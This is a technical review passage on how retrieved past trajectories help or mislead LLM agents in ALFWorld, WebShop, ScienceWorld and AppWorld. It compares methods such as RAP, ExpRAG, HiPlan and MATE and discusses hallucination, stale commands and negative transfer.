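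The weights can change which memory the agent sees. Suppose the agent has to put a clean mug in a cabinet and is still looking for the mug. Its memory holds two runs, with these invented similarities:

| Stored run | Task | Plan | Key: "search mug" | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a plate and put it in a cabinet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.73** | 0.60 |
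| Examine a mug under a desk lamp | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | **0.72** |

With equal weights, RAP retrieves the plate run, which shows how to wash something but not where to look for a mug. With more weight on the key, it retrieves the lamp run, in which an agent found a mug. Once the agent is holding the mug, the key changes to "action clean". If the key similarities are then 0.9 for the plate run and 0.2 for the lamp run, RAP retrieves the plate run with either set of weights.

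The score has no separate term for whether the current room contains the furniture in the stored run, so the model has to detect any mismatch.

### A false belief corrected, and another introduced

Kagaya and colleagues also print ReAct's attempt at the mug task. ReAct searched the drawers first, had found no mug in them by its 23rd step, and eventually failed. Nothing in the printed steps is hallucinated. The mug was on the first shelf, and RAP's agent looked there first, either by chance or because it had learned to from a stored run. The paper does not print the text that RAP retrieved, so it is unclear which.

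A second pair of runs, in which the agent must clean a cloth and put it in a cabinet, is more relevant to hallucination. ReAct's agent found the cloth, took it to the sinks and saw nothing in either basin. It concluded that it needed water to clean the cloth, looked for some at the toilet, and failed. ALFWorld doesn't require water for cleaning. RAP's agent also reached an empty basin, but it wrote "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1", and the command worked. A stored run in which an agent cleaned something at an empty sink would correct the false belief that water is needed.

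But RAP's agent then got the number of cabinets wrong, which ReAct had counted correctly. It wrote that it needed to put the cloth in one of cabinets 1 to 6, but the room had only four. The wrong number may well have come from a retrieved run in a room with six cabinets. RAP's agent went to cabinet 3, which does exist, so the run counted as a success despite the hallucination.

### What RAP's results measure

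Kagaya and colleagues measured task success and, for WebShop, how well the purchase matched the request. They did not count hallucinations. Their 2024 results come from models that newer models outperform. The table gives success rates in percent, with ReAct as the no-memory baseline.

| Environment and model | Attempts | Source of RAP's memory | ReAct | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 | 3 | Earlier attempts at test tasks | 52.2 | 85.8 |
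| ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 | 3 | Training tasks as well | 52.2 | 91.0 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-4 | 3 | Earlier attempts at test tasks | 85.8 | 94.8 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 | 1 | Training tasks | 44.0 | 63.4 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 2 13B | 1 | Training tasks, run by GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 27.6 |
| WebShop, GPT-3.5 | 3 | Earlier attempts at test tasks | 35.0 | 48.0 |

In RAP's main results, the agent gets three attempts at each task, and successes from earlier attempts are added to its memory. An agent that fails to find a mug on its first attempt can therefore use a success from a different test task on its second attempt. This setup also requires a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded, which an agent in ordinary use may not have.

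Going from one attempt to three raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 28 points using RAP with training memory, but by only 8 points using ReAct. One likely reason is that the team ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output every time for the same prompt. ReAct's prompt stayed the same between attempts, while RAP's changed as its memory grew.

The single-attempt rows are therefore the better test of retrieval. GPT-3.5's gain of 19 points is still large. Llama 2 13B gained only 7 points from memories that GPT-3.5 had produced. Experience can thus pass from one model to another, but the weaker model benefited less.

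Some of the improvement in WebShop was also possible without a memory of other tasks. ADaPT, an agent that splits a task into smaller ones when it gets stuck, completed 43 percent of tasks with GPT-3.5, compared with RAP's 48 percent. In the printed WebShop runs, a shopper wants foundation in the color "mn4", and both ReAct and RAP open a product that offers it. ReAct selects and buys "lw2", while RAP lists nearly all the options and selects "mn4".

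The team also tested RAP with two models that read images, on five tasks each from Franka Kitchen and Meta-World, two robot-arm simulations. The tasks included opening a microwave and hammering a screw. Each model wrote plans, which a small network trained on 25 demonstrations per task turned into movements. With LLaVA, success rose from 43.4 to 61.6 percent in Franka Kitchen and from 65.4 to 79.2 percent in Meta-World. With CogVLM, it rose from 44.2 to 56.9 percent and from 61.5 to 68.8 percent. The paper describes the baseline only as the base model, so some of the gain may come from seeing any worked example at all.

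Kagaya and colleagues then varied what the retriever compares. In ALFWorld with GPT-3.5 and three attempts, RAP completed 82.1 percent of tasks when it matched only actions and 84.3 percent when it matched only observations. Switching between the two, as the full system does, gave 85.8 percent, and using images of the rooms instead of text observations gave 86.6 percent. The best and worst versions differ by only six of the 134 test tasks. In WebShop with Llama 2 13B, the versions ranged from 33 to 36 percent, compared with 31 percent for ReAct. The weakest version gave most of the benefit in ALFWorld but less than half of it in WebShop.

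### How much the search matters

Although the choice of key makes little difference in ALFWorld, the relevance of the retrieved run does matter there. In ExpeL's experiments, success was 59 percent when the agent retrieved trajectories from similar tasks and 42.5 percent when it drew successful trajectories at random. ReAct reached 40 percent, so relevance accounted for nearly all of the gain. The RAP experiments cannot show whether any successful run would have worked as well, because they have no version that retrieves runs at random.

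Matching the agent's latest reasoning step to stored ones scored 48.5 percent. ExpeL suggests that this did worse than matching tasks because the examples changed mid-run. RAP also changes its examples mid-run but still does well, perhaps because its retrieval score includes the task and the overall plan, which keeps the search from drifting to unrelated tasks.

ExpeL also counts invalid actions, which the RAP paper does not. With retrieved trajectories alone, invalid actions in ALFWorld fell 31 percent, from 2.84 to 1.95 per run. The runs were also 12 percent shorter, which explains only part of the drop. In WebShop, however, invalid actions rose from 0.42 to 0.61 per run with retrieved trajectories alone, while written lessons alone lowered them to 0.26. Retrieving whole trajectories therefore does not reliably reduce invalid actions, though not every invalid action is a hallucination.

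Similarity search works less well when the objects are unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) tested whether six retrieval methods could find runs with the same procedure but different objects. Its measure is mean average precision, which is high when relevant runs appear near the top of the results. Methods that scored 84 percent in familiar contexts scored 59 percent in new ones. The score fell by only 11 points when the search used summaries written by a language model.

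Tests on the same benchmark showed that sentence-transformers, a common family of models for turning text into vectors, treat a procedure as an unordered set of words. They produce similar vectors for washing a mug and then putting it away, and for putting it away and then washing it. RAP, ExpeL and the newer HiPlan all use sentence-transformers, so they may retrieve a run that has the right objects and actions but in the wrong order for the task, and leave the planner to correct the order.

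### Searching by milestone

HiPlan (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves pieces of past runs that are smaller than a full run and larger than a single action. GPT-4o divided 500 successful ALFWorld trajectories into 2,945 milestones, such as picking up a bar of soap. Each milestone comes with the part of the run that reached it, which averages fewer than two actions. A milestone is easy to reuse in other tasks that share it, but on its own it lacks the context of the original run.

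HiPlan searches at two levels. At the start, it retrieves the two stored tasks most similar to the new one, and the language model uses them to write a list of milestones. Then, at every step, it retrieves two stored milestones that resemble the current one. The model reads these and the history so far, then writes a hint that describes the agent's situation and what remains to be done, and corrects the last action if it was wrong.

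The table gives success rates in percent. TRAD is an earlier method that retrieves individual steps by comparing the agent's thoughts with stored ones.

| Environment and model | ReAct | TRAD | HiPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Mixtral 8x22B | 59 | 78 | 82 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 79 | 94 |
| WebShop, Mixtral 8x22B | 19 | 4 | 36 |
| WebShop, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 14 | 40 |

Retrieving smaller pieces of past experience does not always work better. TRAD retrieves the smallest pieces, yet it did worse than ReAct in WebShop with Mixtral. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise from low-level examples. They built the WebShop version of TRAD themselves because the original TRAD paper had no WebShop tests.

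In HiPlan's ablation, an agent that retrieved similar tasks but had no milestone list or hints did worst. Adding the list helped modestly, and adding hints raised success by another 11 to 32 points in ALFWorld and 9 to 11 points in WebShop. But a hint combines retrieved experience with a fresh check of the agent's situation at every step, and that check could help without any memory. In WebShop, the prompt for writing hints also includes an instruction to suggest only actions available on the current page. To isolate the effect of memory, Li and colleagues kept the hints but removed the retrieved milestones. Success fell in both environments and with both models, so these finer-grained memories contributed to the gain from hints but don't account for all of it.

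Li and colleagues did not count hallucinations either, but their description of HiPlan's failures includes several. One agent, looking for an egg, spent more than 40 steps reopening the same places and trying to use a dining table that did not exist. Another, which had to put a cooled tomato in the microwave, moved on as though it had cooled the tomato, although cooling was a milestone on its own list. In WebShop, agents sometimes got stuck clicking buttons that were not on the page.

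## What a model takes from a retrieved example

HiPlan's agents sometimes invented objects even when their prompts included pieces of successful runs. A retrieved run can help an agent in several ways, most of them unrelated to which objects are in the room.

Suppose an agent must cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. Its memory returns a run from another kitchen, in which an agent cooled an apple and put it on a table. The run shows the command format, such as "cool apple 1 with fridge 1", and an order of sub-goals: find the object, take it, cool it, put it down. It also contains facts about the environment. Some hold in every ALFWorld kitchen, such as the fact that the agent can carry only one object at a time. Others hold only in the kitchen of the stored run, where the apple was on countertop 2. The agent can also copy the whole run line by line as its answer, including the step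 that puts the object on a table instead of in the microwave.

The command format and the general rules help ground the agent's plan in how the simulator works. They could correct a wording error or a false belief, like the one about needing water to clean a cloth. The order of sub-goals helps prevent skipped steps, but these are mostly not hallucinations. The apple's location and the copied answer come from the other kitchen, so an agent that follows them without checking its own observations may walk to a table that isn't there.

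### ExpRAG and the missing demonstration

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested a simple experience memory called ExpRAG. It stores whole trajectories, including failures. For each new task, it retrieves the trajectories with the most similar task descriptions and puts them in the prompt, labeled as successes or failures. The trajectories come from a scripted expert supplied with each simulator, so the agent starts with a large memory that it did not have to collect itself.

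Retrieval raised the success rate of Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, from 4.48 to 64.18 percent in ALFWorld and from 10.40 to 35.24 percent in ScienceWorld. The higher figure in each pair is the best of 18 retrieval settings, but the gains are much too large to be explained by picking the best setting.

A bigger concern is that the baseline prompt has no worked example. It lists the commands, gives "go to shelf 1" as an example and asks for one command at a time, whereas the ReAct baselines in the RAP and ExpeL experiments had fixed demonstrations. Part of ExpRAG's gain may therefore come from seeing any run at all, since any run shows how the simulator replies and how to refer to numbered objects. Ferraz and colleagues did not test a fixed or randomly chosen example, so their results cannot show how large that part is. They also report success rates, not hallucinations.

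Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, ran the missing comparison in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and shopping. The table shows the GPT-4o results in percent. The last column counts only tasks that the agent completed in repeated runs.

| Example in the prompt | Tasks completed | Completed repeatedly |
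|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 |
| One fixed, handwritten run | 50.6 | 40.5 |
| One random run by the agent | 58.9 | 43.5 |
| The most similar run by the agent | 64.0 | 57.1 |

Retrieving the most similar run added 29 points over using no example, but a fixed example added more than half of that. Choosing a similar run instead of a random one added only 5 points, although it had a larger effect on reliability.

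Applying these proportions to ExpRAG would be a mistake. In ExpeL's ALFWorld experiment, the agent already had fixed demonstrations, and adding randomly chosen runs barely helped, while adding similar ones helped a lot. An AppWorld agent probably has more to learn from any example, because it has to work with 457 functions, while ALFWorld has about a dozen commands.

### How many examples help

The next table shows Ministral's success rates, in percent, when ExpRAG retrieves once at the start from its full memory.

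| Retrieved runs | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.48 | 10.40 |
| 1 | 39.30 | 26.62 |
| 2 | 50.99 | 34.67 |
| 4 | 64.18 | 33.56 |

The first run accounts for more than half of the gain in both environments, as expected if the agent is partly learning what a run looks like. But an agent should not need four runs to learn the command format, so the later runs in ALFWorld probably help in another way, perhaps by raising the chance that at least one run fits the task.

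More examples also shortened the runs. In ALFWorld, the average fell from 48 steps, just under the limit of 50, to 34 with one example and 26 with four. Shorter runs could by themselves lower the number of hallucinations per task.

In ScienceWorld, Ministral stopped improving after two examples. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that more examples add noise or exceed what the model can use in a long prompt. A long-context version of Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving, from 17.45 percent with two examples to 23.49 percent with four, while the standard version did not. The two versions also differ in their training, so context length may not be the only reason.

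A second example is more useful if it covers what the first one lacks. In AppWorld, two random runs did no better than one. Gupta and colleagues got their best result, 65.8 percent, by choosing two runs that together covered the new task. Choosing the two most similar runs separately, with the same similarity measure, gave 64.9 percent, so choosing them as a set added only 0.9 percentage points.

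The layout of the examples can matter more than their number. With four example runs in JSON, a structured format that labels each message, Qwen 2.5 7B completed 83.6 percent of ALFWorld tasks. With the runs in plain text, it completed 1.5 percent, compared with 29.9 percent with no examples. Ministral fell less, from 64.2 to 48.5 percent. Ferraz and colleagues do not report what Qwen wrote when it failed, so it is unclear whether the plain-text runs led it to invent things or only to write commands that the simulator rejected.

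### Examples from a different task

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that agents depend on close resemblance between the example and the new task, and that this accounts for much of what looks like reasoning. ReAct's ALFWorld prompt contains two demonstrations of the same task type as the new task, with written thoughts between the actions. The researchers varied these demonstrations and measured how often four models of the time succeeded.

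Moving all the thoughts to the start of the demonstration improved success for the three GPT models, with GPT-4 rising from 23.3 to 43.3 percent. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase containing no information about the task raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 27.6 to 30 percent and GPT-4 from 23.3 to 36.6 percent, but lowered Claude 3 Opus from 56.6 to 30 percent. The conclusion that the content of the thoughts hardly matters therefore fits the GPT models better than it fits Claude.

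Changing the task in the demonstrations had a much larger effect. The table gives success rates in percent. In the last column, the demonstrations show the right task but use synonyms for objects and furniture, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet".

| Model | Both examples match | One from another task | Both from another task | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
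| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 60 | 6.6 | 50 |

When both examples came from another task, every model nearly always failed. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving and imitating an approximate match from the prompt.

Another possible reason for the collapse is that the agent never saw a command it needed. ReAct's original prompt does not list the commands, so the agent has to learn them from the demonstrations. For tasks that involve putting an object somewhere, the replacement demonstrations showed an agent examining an object under a lamp, which does not require putting anything down.

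Two further tests with GPT-3.5 Instruct are harder to explain this way. When the demonstrations showed how to put one object somewhere and the new task was to put two there, success fell from 52 to 9 percent, even though the agent only had to repeat the steps it had seen. When the demonstrations showed how to heat an object, which includes picking it up and putting it in the microwave, success on plain placing tasks fell from 18 percent to zero.

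The synonym test bears more directly on hallucination. An agent that copies "cupboard 1" from a demonstration into a kitchen that lists "cabinet 1" has named an object that is not there. Such copying could be why GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, but the study does not break down the errors, and GPT-3.5 Instruct was unaffected. In the same study, 40 percent of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took immediately after a thought were invalid. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) is the later journal version.

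ExpRAG's experiments test mismatched examples in prompts that list the commands. Ferraz and colleagues divided ALFWorld's six task types into two groups. The "easy" tasks are placing an object, cleaning and placing one, and examining one under a lamp. The "hard" tasks are heating and placing an object, cooling and placing one, and placing two objects. They then restricted the memory to one group or the other. These are Ministral's success rates, in percent, with four examples and one-time retrieval.

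| Runs in the memory | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 0.00 |
| Easy tasks only | 63.01 | 7.11 |
| Hard tasks only | 40.19 | 62.84 |
| Both | 63.47 | 65.03 |

On hard tasks, the agent succeeded 62.84 percent of the time when given runs from hard tasks, but only 7.11 percent when given runs from easy tasks. Command format cannot explain much of that difference, since the easy-task runs also show how to move around, open things and pick things up, though not how to heat or cool an object or go back for a second one. The hard-task runs therefore seem to supply mainly a procedure. This agrees with Verma and colleagues' finding that similarity matters.

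With ExpRAG, runs from hard tasks raised success on easy tasks from 8.22 to 40.19 percent, so the agent could often use a run that contained steps it did not need. In Verma and colleagues' test, by contrast, demonstrations of heating did not help with placing. The two tests used different models and prompts, and ExpRAG's command list may explain the difference in results.

Runs of easy tasks also helped some models with hard ones. Given four such runs, the long-context version of Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 3.28 to 34.43 percent on hard tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 3.28 percent. The standard version of Qwen rose from 22.95 to 42.62 percent, but Ferraz and colleagues suspect that it was trained on ALFWorld tasks or close variants. In AppWorld, GPT-4o completed 38.7 percent of harder tasks with two retrieved runs and 33.6 percent with the fixed one, although none of the retrieved runs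 used the unfamiliar apps these tasks involve.

ExpRAG's mismatch results for ScienceWorld may contain a misprint. With four examples and one-time retrieval, the paper reports 41.57 percent on easy tasks with hard-task memory and 20.39 percent with easy-task memory. With one or two examples, easy-task memory did better, as expected, so the two rows appear to be swapped. If so, hard-task memory scored 17.71 percent on hard tasks with four examples, about the same as with one, and the decline from 17.97 to 13.02 percent that the paper presents as a harmful effect of extra runs did not happen.

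### Choosing examples once or at every step

Ferraz and colleagues also tested a version of ExpRAG that, like RAP, searches its memory during the task. At every step, it searches again using the record of the run so far and replaces the earlier examples with the new results.

With four examples from the full memory, Ministral's overall success on ALFWorld hardly changed between one search and repeated searches, going from 64.18 to 63.81 percent. But with repeated searches, success on easy tasks rose from 63.47 to 70.55 percent, while success on hard tasks fell from 65.03 to 55.74 percent.

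Ferraz and colleagues suggest that constantly replacing the retrieved example removes the context for earlier decisions. Suppose an agent retrieves a run about cooling an object and carries its tomato to the fridge. At the next step, it retrieves a run about heating a potato in the microwave. The walk to the fridge is still in the agent's history, but the run that led to it has been replaced. The agent may now follow the new example and heat the tomato.

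Replacing examples cannot be the whole problem, though. When the memory held only hard-task runs, the agent replaced its examples just as often, and its success on hard tasks rose slightly, from 62.84 to 65.57 percent. The drop occurred when the memory also held easy-task runs, which suggests that the agent was replacing relevant examples with less relevant ones. The two versions also search differently. A one-time search compares task descriptions, while a repeated search compares whole records. These mention a lot of furniture, so the search may match a similar room instead of a similar task.

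In *DICE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) got better results when their system chose demonstrations again at each step instead of only once. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, success rose from 61.2 to 67.9 percent in ALFWorld and from 31.3 to 35 percent in WebShop.

Their method starts from the idea that a demonstration mixes transferable knowledge, which also applies to the new task, with details that do not apply and may mislead the model. Ideally, it would choose the stored run $d_i$ with the lowest score:

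$$J_i = I(d_i; \mathrm{TK}_i) - \beta\, I(\mathrm{TK}_i; A_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{TK}_i$ is the transferable knowledge in the run, $A_t$ is the agent's next action, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. A run scores well if its transferable knowledge contains little detail specific to that run but is highly informative about the next action. Wang and colleagues prove that, with $\beta = 1$, a lower score gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model may do on new cases than on cases it has seen.

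The system cannot calculate this score, because the next action is what the agent is trying to find. Instead, a small language model extracts the transferable knowledge from each stored run and predicts what knowledge the current situation requires, and the system picks the run whose knowledge matches most closely. It treats the first term as equal for all runs, so it does not penalize misleading details. The complete run still goes into the prompt, so the apple on countertop 2 would still be there. The experiments support choosing examples by the lesson the agent needs next, but they do not show that the agent ignores the rest of the example.

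Gupta and colleagues' agent kept its full examples throughout the task instead of replacing them. At each step it also received up to two short excerpts, chosen by comparing its latest thought with stored thoughts. The excerpts generally helped and added little to the cost. But with the best pair of full examples, the agent completed 65.8 percent of tasks with or without the excerpts.

### Training a model to use its examples

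An ordinary language model has had little practice working from another agent's run. Ferraz and colleagues tried to teach this skill with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained models on successful runs of easy tasks and tested them on hard ones. In one version, ExpRAG-LoRA, each training example also included two retrieved runs so the model could learn to use them.

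The table shows success on hard ALFWorld tasks, in percent. Wherever the agent used retrieval in the test, it retrieved two hard-task runs.

| Model | Retrieval only | Ordinary LoRA | Ordinary LoRA, retrieval in the test | ExpRAG-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, long context | 54.1 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

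Ministral reached 88.5 percent after training with retrieved runs, against 34.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Training explains only part of that gap, because the ordinary model also had no hard-task runs to read. With them, it reached 67.2 percent, so training with retrieved runs added the remaining 21 points. Gemma gained far more from this training, since retrieval had barely helped it before.

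These experiments also help with the missing-demonstration problem. Without any retrieved runs, the ordinary fine-tuned Ministral completed 98.6 percent of easy ALFWorld tasks, so it could already write commands and read the simulator's replies. Retrieval still nearly doubled its success on hard tasks. The retrieved runs must have given it more than the general format, most likely the procedures for heating an object, cooling an object and placing two objects.

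The trained agent does not seem to rely mainly on copying locations either. In a later test with three repetitions, ExpRAG-LoRA completed 91.8 percent of hard tasks with its full memory of 1,805 runs and 83.6 percent with 15 runs, five for each task type. A memory of 15 runs could rarely match both the object and the room, but it could still show the procedure.

In ScienceWorld, Ministral's success rate on hard tasks was 15.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, 28.1 percent with retrieval added at test time, and 42.2 percent with ExpRAG-LoRA. But ExpRAG-LoRA training also made the agent dependent on its memory. With an empty memory, its success rate in ScienceWorld was 3.1 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for the ordinary fine-tuned model. In ALFWorld, both models scored roughly 31 percent without a memory.

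### Retrieving failed attempts

Ferraz and colleagues then replaced the expert runs with first attempts at the test tasks. In ALFWorld, all 61 had failed. Even so, ExpRAG-LoRA's success on hard tasks rose from 30.6 percent with an empty memory to 60.7 percent. The ordinary fine-tuned model did not improve, and the untrained model stayed at zero.

The ExpRAG-LoRA agent completes almost a third of these tasks with no memory, so a complete set of failures probably came from the model before training. Ferraz and colleagues, however, describe the failures as the agent's own, and they interpret the gain as a sign that the trained agent can revisit mistakes and learn from them.

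The failed runs could also have helped in a simpler way, by showing the agent where things are. A first attempt at the same task takes place in the same kitchen, so its observations may reveal which drawer holds the tomato, which an expert run from another kitchen cannot do. Retrieval would then ground the agent in its current situation even though the stored plan was bad. Removing the observations from the failed runs, or retrieving failures only from other kitchens, would help to show which explanation is right.

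In ScienceWorld, failed attempts did not help in the same way. Used alone, they raised ExpRAG-LoRA's success only from 3.1 to 4.7 percent and lowered the ordinary fine-tuned model's from 14.6 to 6.2 percent. When Ferraz and colleagues added them to the expert memory, ExpRAG-LoRA's success fell from 47.9 to 29.7 percent. The prompt had room for only two runs, so a failed attempt at the same task could displace an expert's success. In ALFWorld, adding failures to the small memory of 15 expert runs similarly lowered success from 83.6 to 70.5 percent, but adding them to the full expert memory did no harm.

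## When a successful memory produces a bad plan

Successful runs can also mislead an agent, even when everything in them is true. The simulator's commands may have changed since the run, or the new task may start from a different state or have the opposite goal. An agent may also treat a remembered check as proof that its own work is correct. Negative transfer occurs when retrieved experience causes an agent to fail a task that it completes without that experience. To detect it, researchers have to compare each task's results with and without memory.

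In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in ALFWorld, using a memory with outdated command wording.

### Nineteen outdated lines

The memory held 252 successful runs from the Memp project, recorded under an older set of ALFWorld commands. For each of the 134 test tasks, the system retrieved ten similar runs. Every prompt also contained one fixed demonstration, so the no-memory baseline had an example too. The agent had one attempt at each task, with a limit of 30 steps.

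Li and colleagues' method, MATE, edits the retrieved runs before they enter the prompt and does not use a language model to do so. It removes the old instructions and pairs each action with the observations before and after it. It replaces a command only if the command exactly matches an entry in a fixed list of old and new wordings. Finally, it cuts the result to a length limit.

The table gives success rates in percent for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads.

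| Retrieved memory in the prompt | Average length | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Raw runs | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Raw runs, shortened | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full runs with current command wording | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
| Only the actions from MATE's runs | 290 | 79.1 | 91.8 |

The 14B agent completed 27 tasks with the raw runs in its prompt, down from 97. Changing 19 of 877 lines to the current wording raised the number to 110, although the prompt was almost as long as before. Shortening the raw runs raised it only to 31, so the long prompt was not the main problem for this model.

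Li and colleagues do not say where the 877 lines come from. At 15,401 tokens, the lines would average about 18 tokens each, so they are probably the ten runs in a typical prompt. Each run would then contain about two outdated lines. If the outdated command is one that most tasks need, such as the one for putting an object down, two lines per run could be enough to block an agent at the last step of nearly every task.

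The 72B model was less easily misled. Raw runs lowered its score by 17.9 points, and shortening them recovered 11.2 points. Shortening also removes some of the outdated commands, so the shorter length may not account for all of the recovery. Correcting the wording in the full runs recovered the whole loss, but put the agent only one task ahead of the no-memory baseline. MATE, which both corrects and shortens the runs, put it eight tasks ahead.

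The evidence that outdated wording does harm is very strong. With MATE, the 14B agent completed 85 tasks that it had failed with raw runs, and failed only three that it had completed. The evidence that the repaired memory beats no memory is weaker. The 6-point gain at 72B was statistically significant, but the 9-point gain at 14B was not after correction for multiple comparisons.

The 14B agent did about as well with only the actions from past runs as with MATE's full records, which also include the old observations. It completed 15 tasks with the full records that it failed with actions alone, and 12 tasks with actions alone that it failed with the full records. The old observations, which described other kitchens, added no measurable benefit.

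Other memory formats built from the same old runs gave very different results. Memp's short scripts gave the 14B agent a success rate of 74.6 percent, probably because an instruction like "put the mug in the cabinet" stays correct when the command changes. ExpeL, which includes whole runs, scored 15.7 percent. The combination of scripts and whole runs, which worked best in Memp's own tests, scored 20.9 percent.

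### 38 tasks harmed, 13 rescued

The problem affected OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as well as Qwen. Raw runs lowered gpt-5.4-mini's success rate from 78.4 to 59.7 percent. Li and colleagues report that the agent completed 38 tasks only without the memory and 13 only with it. The other numbers in this table follow from those counts and the two success rates.

| | Succeeds with memory | Fails with memory | Total |
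|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without memory | 67 | 38 | 105 |
| Fails without memory | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Total | 80 | 54 | 134 |

The memory rescued 13 of the 29 tasks that the agent could not complete without it, or 45 percent, but harmed 36 percent of those that the agent could. The fall in the success rate reflects only the difference between the harmed and rescued tasks, which is 25. The rate would have fallen by the same amount if the memory had harmed 25 tasks and rescued none, and then the best response would be to switch the memory off. Here, an agent that used its memory only when it helped would have completed 118 tasks, or 88.1 percent.

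An unchanged average can be just as misleading. If a memory caused 13 tasks to fail and 13 others to succeed, the success rate would stay the same, and a reader might conclude that the agent had ignored the memory.

Some of these changes may be noise, because the same agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. But if the memory had no effect, the changes should go in each direction about equally often. According to the statistical test, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 13 would have about a 0.06 percent chance of occurring if each of the 51 changed tasks were a coin toss. Running the no-memory agent twice would show how many of the individual harms and rescues are noise.

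The counts also do not show how many harmed tasks involved a hallucination, or how many rescues corrected one. Checking the 51 pairs of runs for false claims about the kitchen would help answer that, though it would miss hallucinations that did not change the outcome.

### The same method with up-to-date runs

With newly collected raw runs from ALFWorld as memory, the 14B agent's success rate rose from 72.4 percent without memory to 79.9 percent, a gain of ten tasks. MATE reached 76.9 percent. Li and colleagues report no significance test for either gain, but both rates are far above 20.1 percent.

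The benefit was clearer in ScienceWorld, where the current agent used runs it had collected itself. Success on 149 tasks rose from 25.5 percent to 38.3 percent with raw runs and to 36.9 percent with MATE.

Raw runs also did better than MATE in TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips that must satisfy a budget and other requirements. The 72B agent met every requirement in 0.3 percent of 1,000 tasks without memory, 11.3 percent when both its planner and its executor received raw runs, and 6.4 percent with MATE. For the 14B agent, the figures were 0.1 percent without memory, 1.8 percent with raw runs, and 0.1 percent with MATE. In this benchmark, MATE replaces the raw runs with a checklist of things to settle, such as transport, meals and total cost. The raw runs evidently contained something useful that the checklist left out, perhaps how one choice limits the next.

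### Is a copied command a hallucination?

Suppose an agent copies "put mug 1 in/on cabinet 1" from a stored run, but the simulator now expects "move mug 1 to cabinet 1". The agent has chosen the right mug, cabinet and step. It did not invent the command, which worked in the runs included in its prompt, but those runs are now out of date.

One could also argue that this is a hallucination. The 14B agent completed most tasks without memory, so the rest of its prompt must have given it enough information to write valid commands. If the prompt states the current commands and the agent uses an old one, the action contradicts the agent's instructions, which counts as a hallucination under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

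When a command has been renamed, "stale evidence" describes the error better than "hallucination" because the agent has only picked the wrong one of two wordings in its prompt. But a plan to visit a countertop that the current kitchen does not list is hallucinated, whether the agent copied the countertop from a retrieved memory or made it up.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a list of old and new wordings can fix a renamed command but not a plan that includes a dishwasher the agent invented. Li and colleagues did not count hallucinations or invalid actions, so the rise from 20.1 to 82.1 percent is mainly evidence about wording.

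If the simulator rejects a command copied from a memory and the agent continues as though it had worked, the agent is hallucinating. An agent that retries the command may just be relying too heavily on the memory.

Agents seem to give memories a lot of weight. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents plausible advice that was wrong for the task. Five models followed it on their first step in 63 to 72 percent of cases. In runs with two Qwen3.5 models, agents led off their usual path by wrong advice returned to it by step 14 only 7 to 15 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 42 percent after helpful advice. The researchers wrote the wrong advice themselves and chose tasks sensitive to memory, so these rates do not show how often real memories mislead agents. But they suggest that an agent may not notice on its own that a memory no longer applies.

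### True on one level, false on the next

A memory can also become false within a single game. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines agents playing puzzle games that come without instructions. The agents wrote scripts and notes as they played and reused them on later levels.

In one game, the action that brings two markers together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, and the direction reverses again on level 6. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 used the level 4 direction on level 5. It could not have found the mistake by checking the record of level 4, because the direction was correct there.

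Two of the agents then changed their scripts to take the direction as an input on each level. On level 6, they tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. The third only replaced the old value with the new one and repeated the mistake on level 6. Across all the games, these three runs cleared at least 179 of 183 levels, so even very capable agents can make this error.

When level 5 begins, the agent has not yet seen which way the controls work, so assuming the old direction still applies is a reasonable first guess. The assumption becomes a hallucination if the agent sees the markers move the wrong way and still plans as though the old direction were correct.

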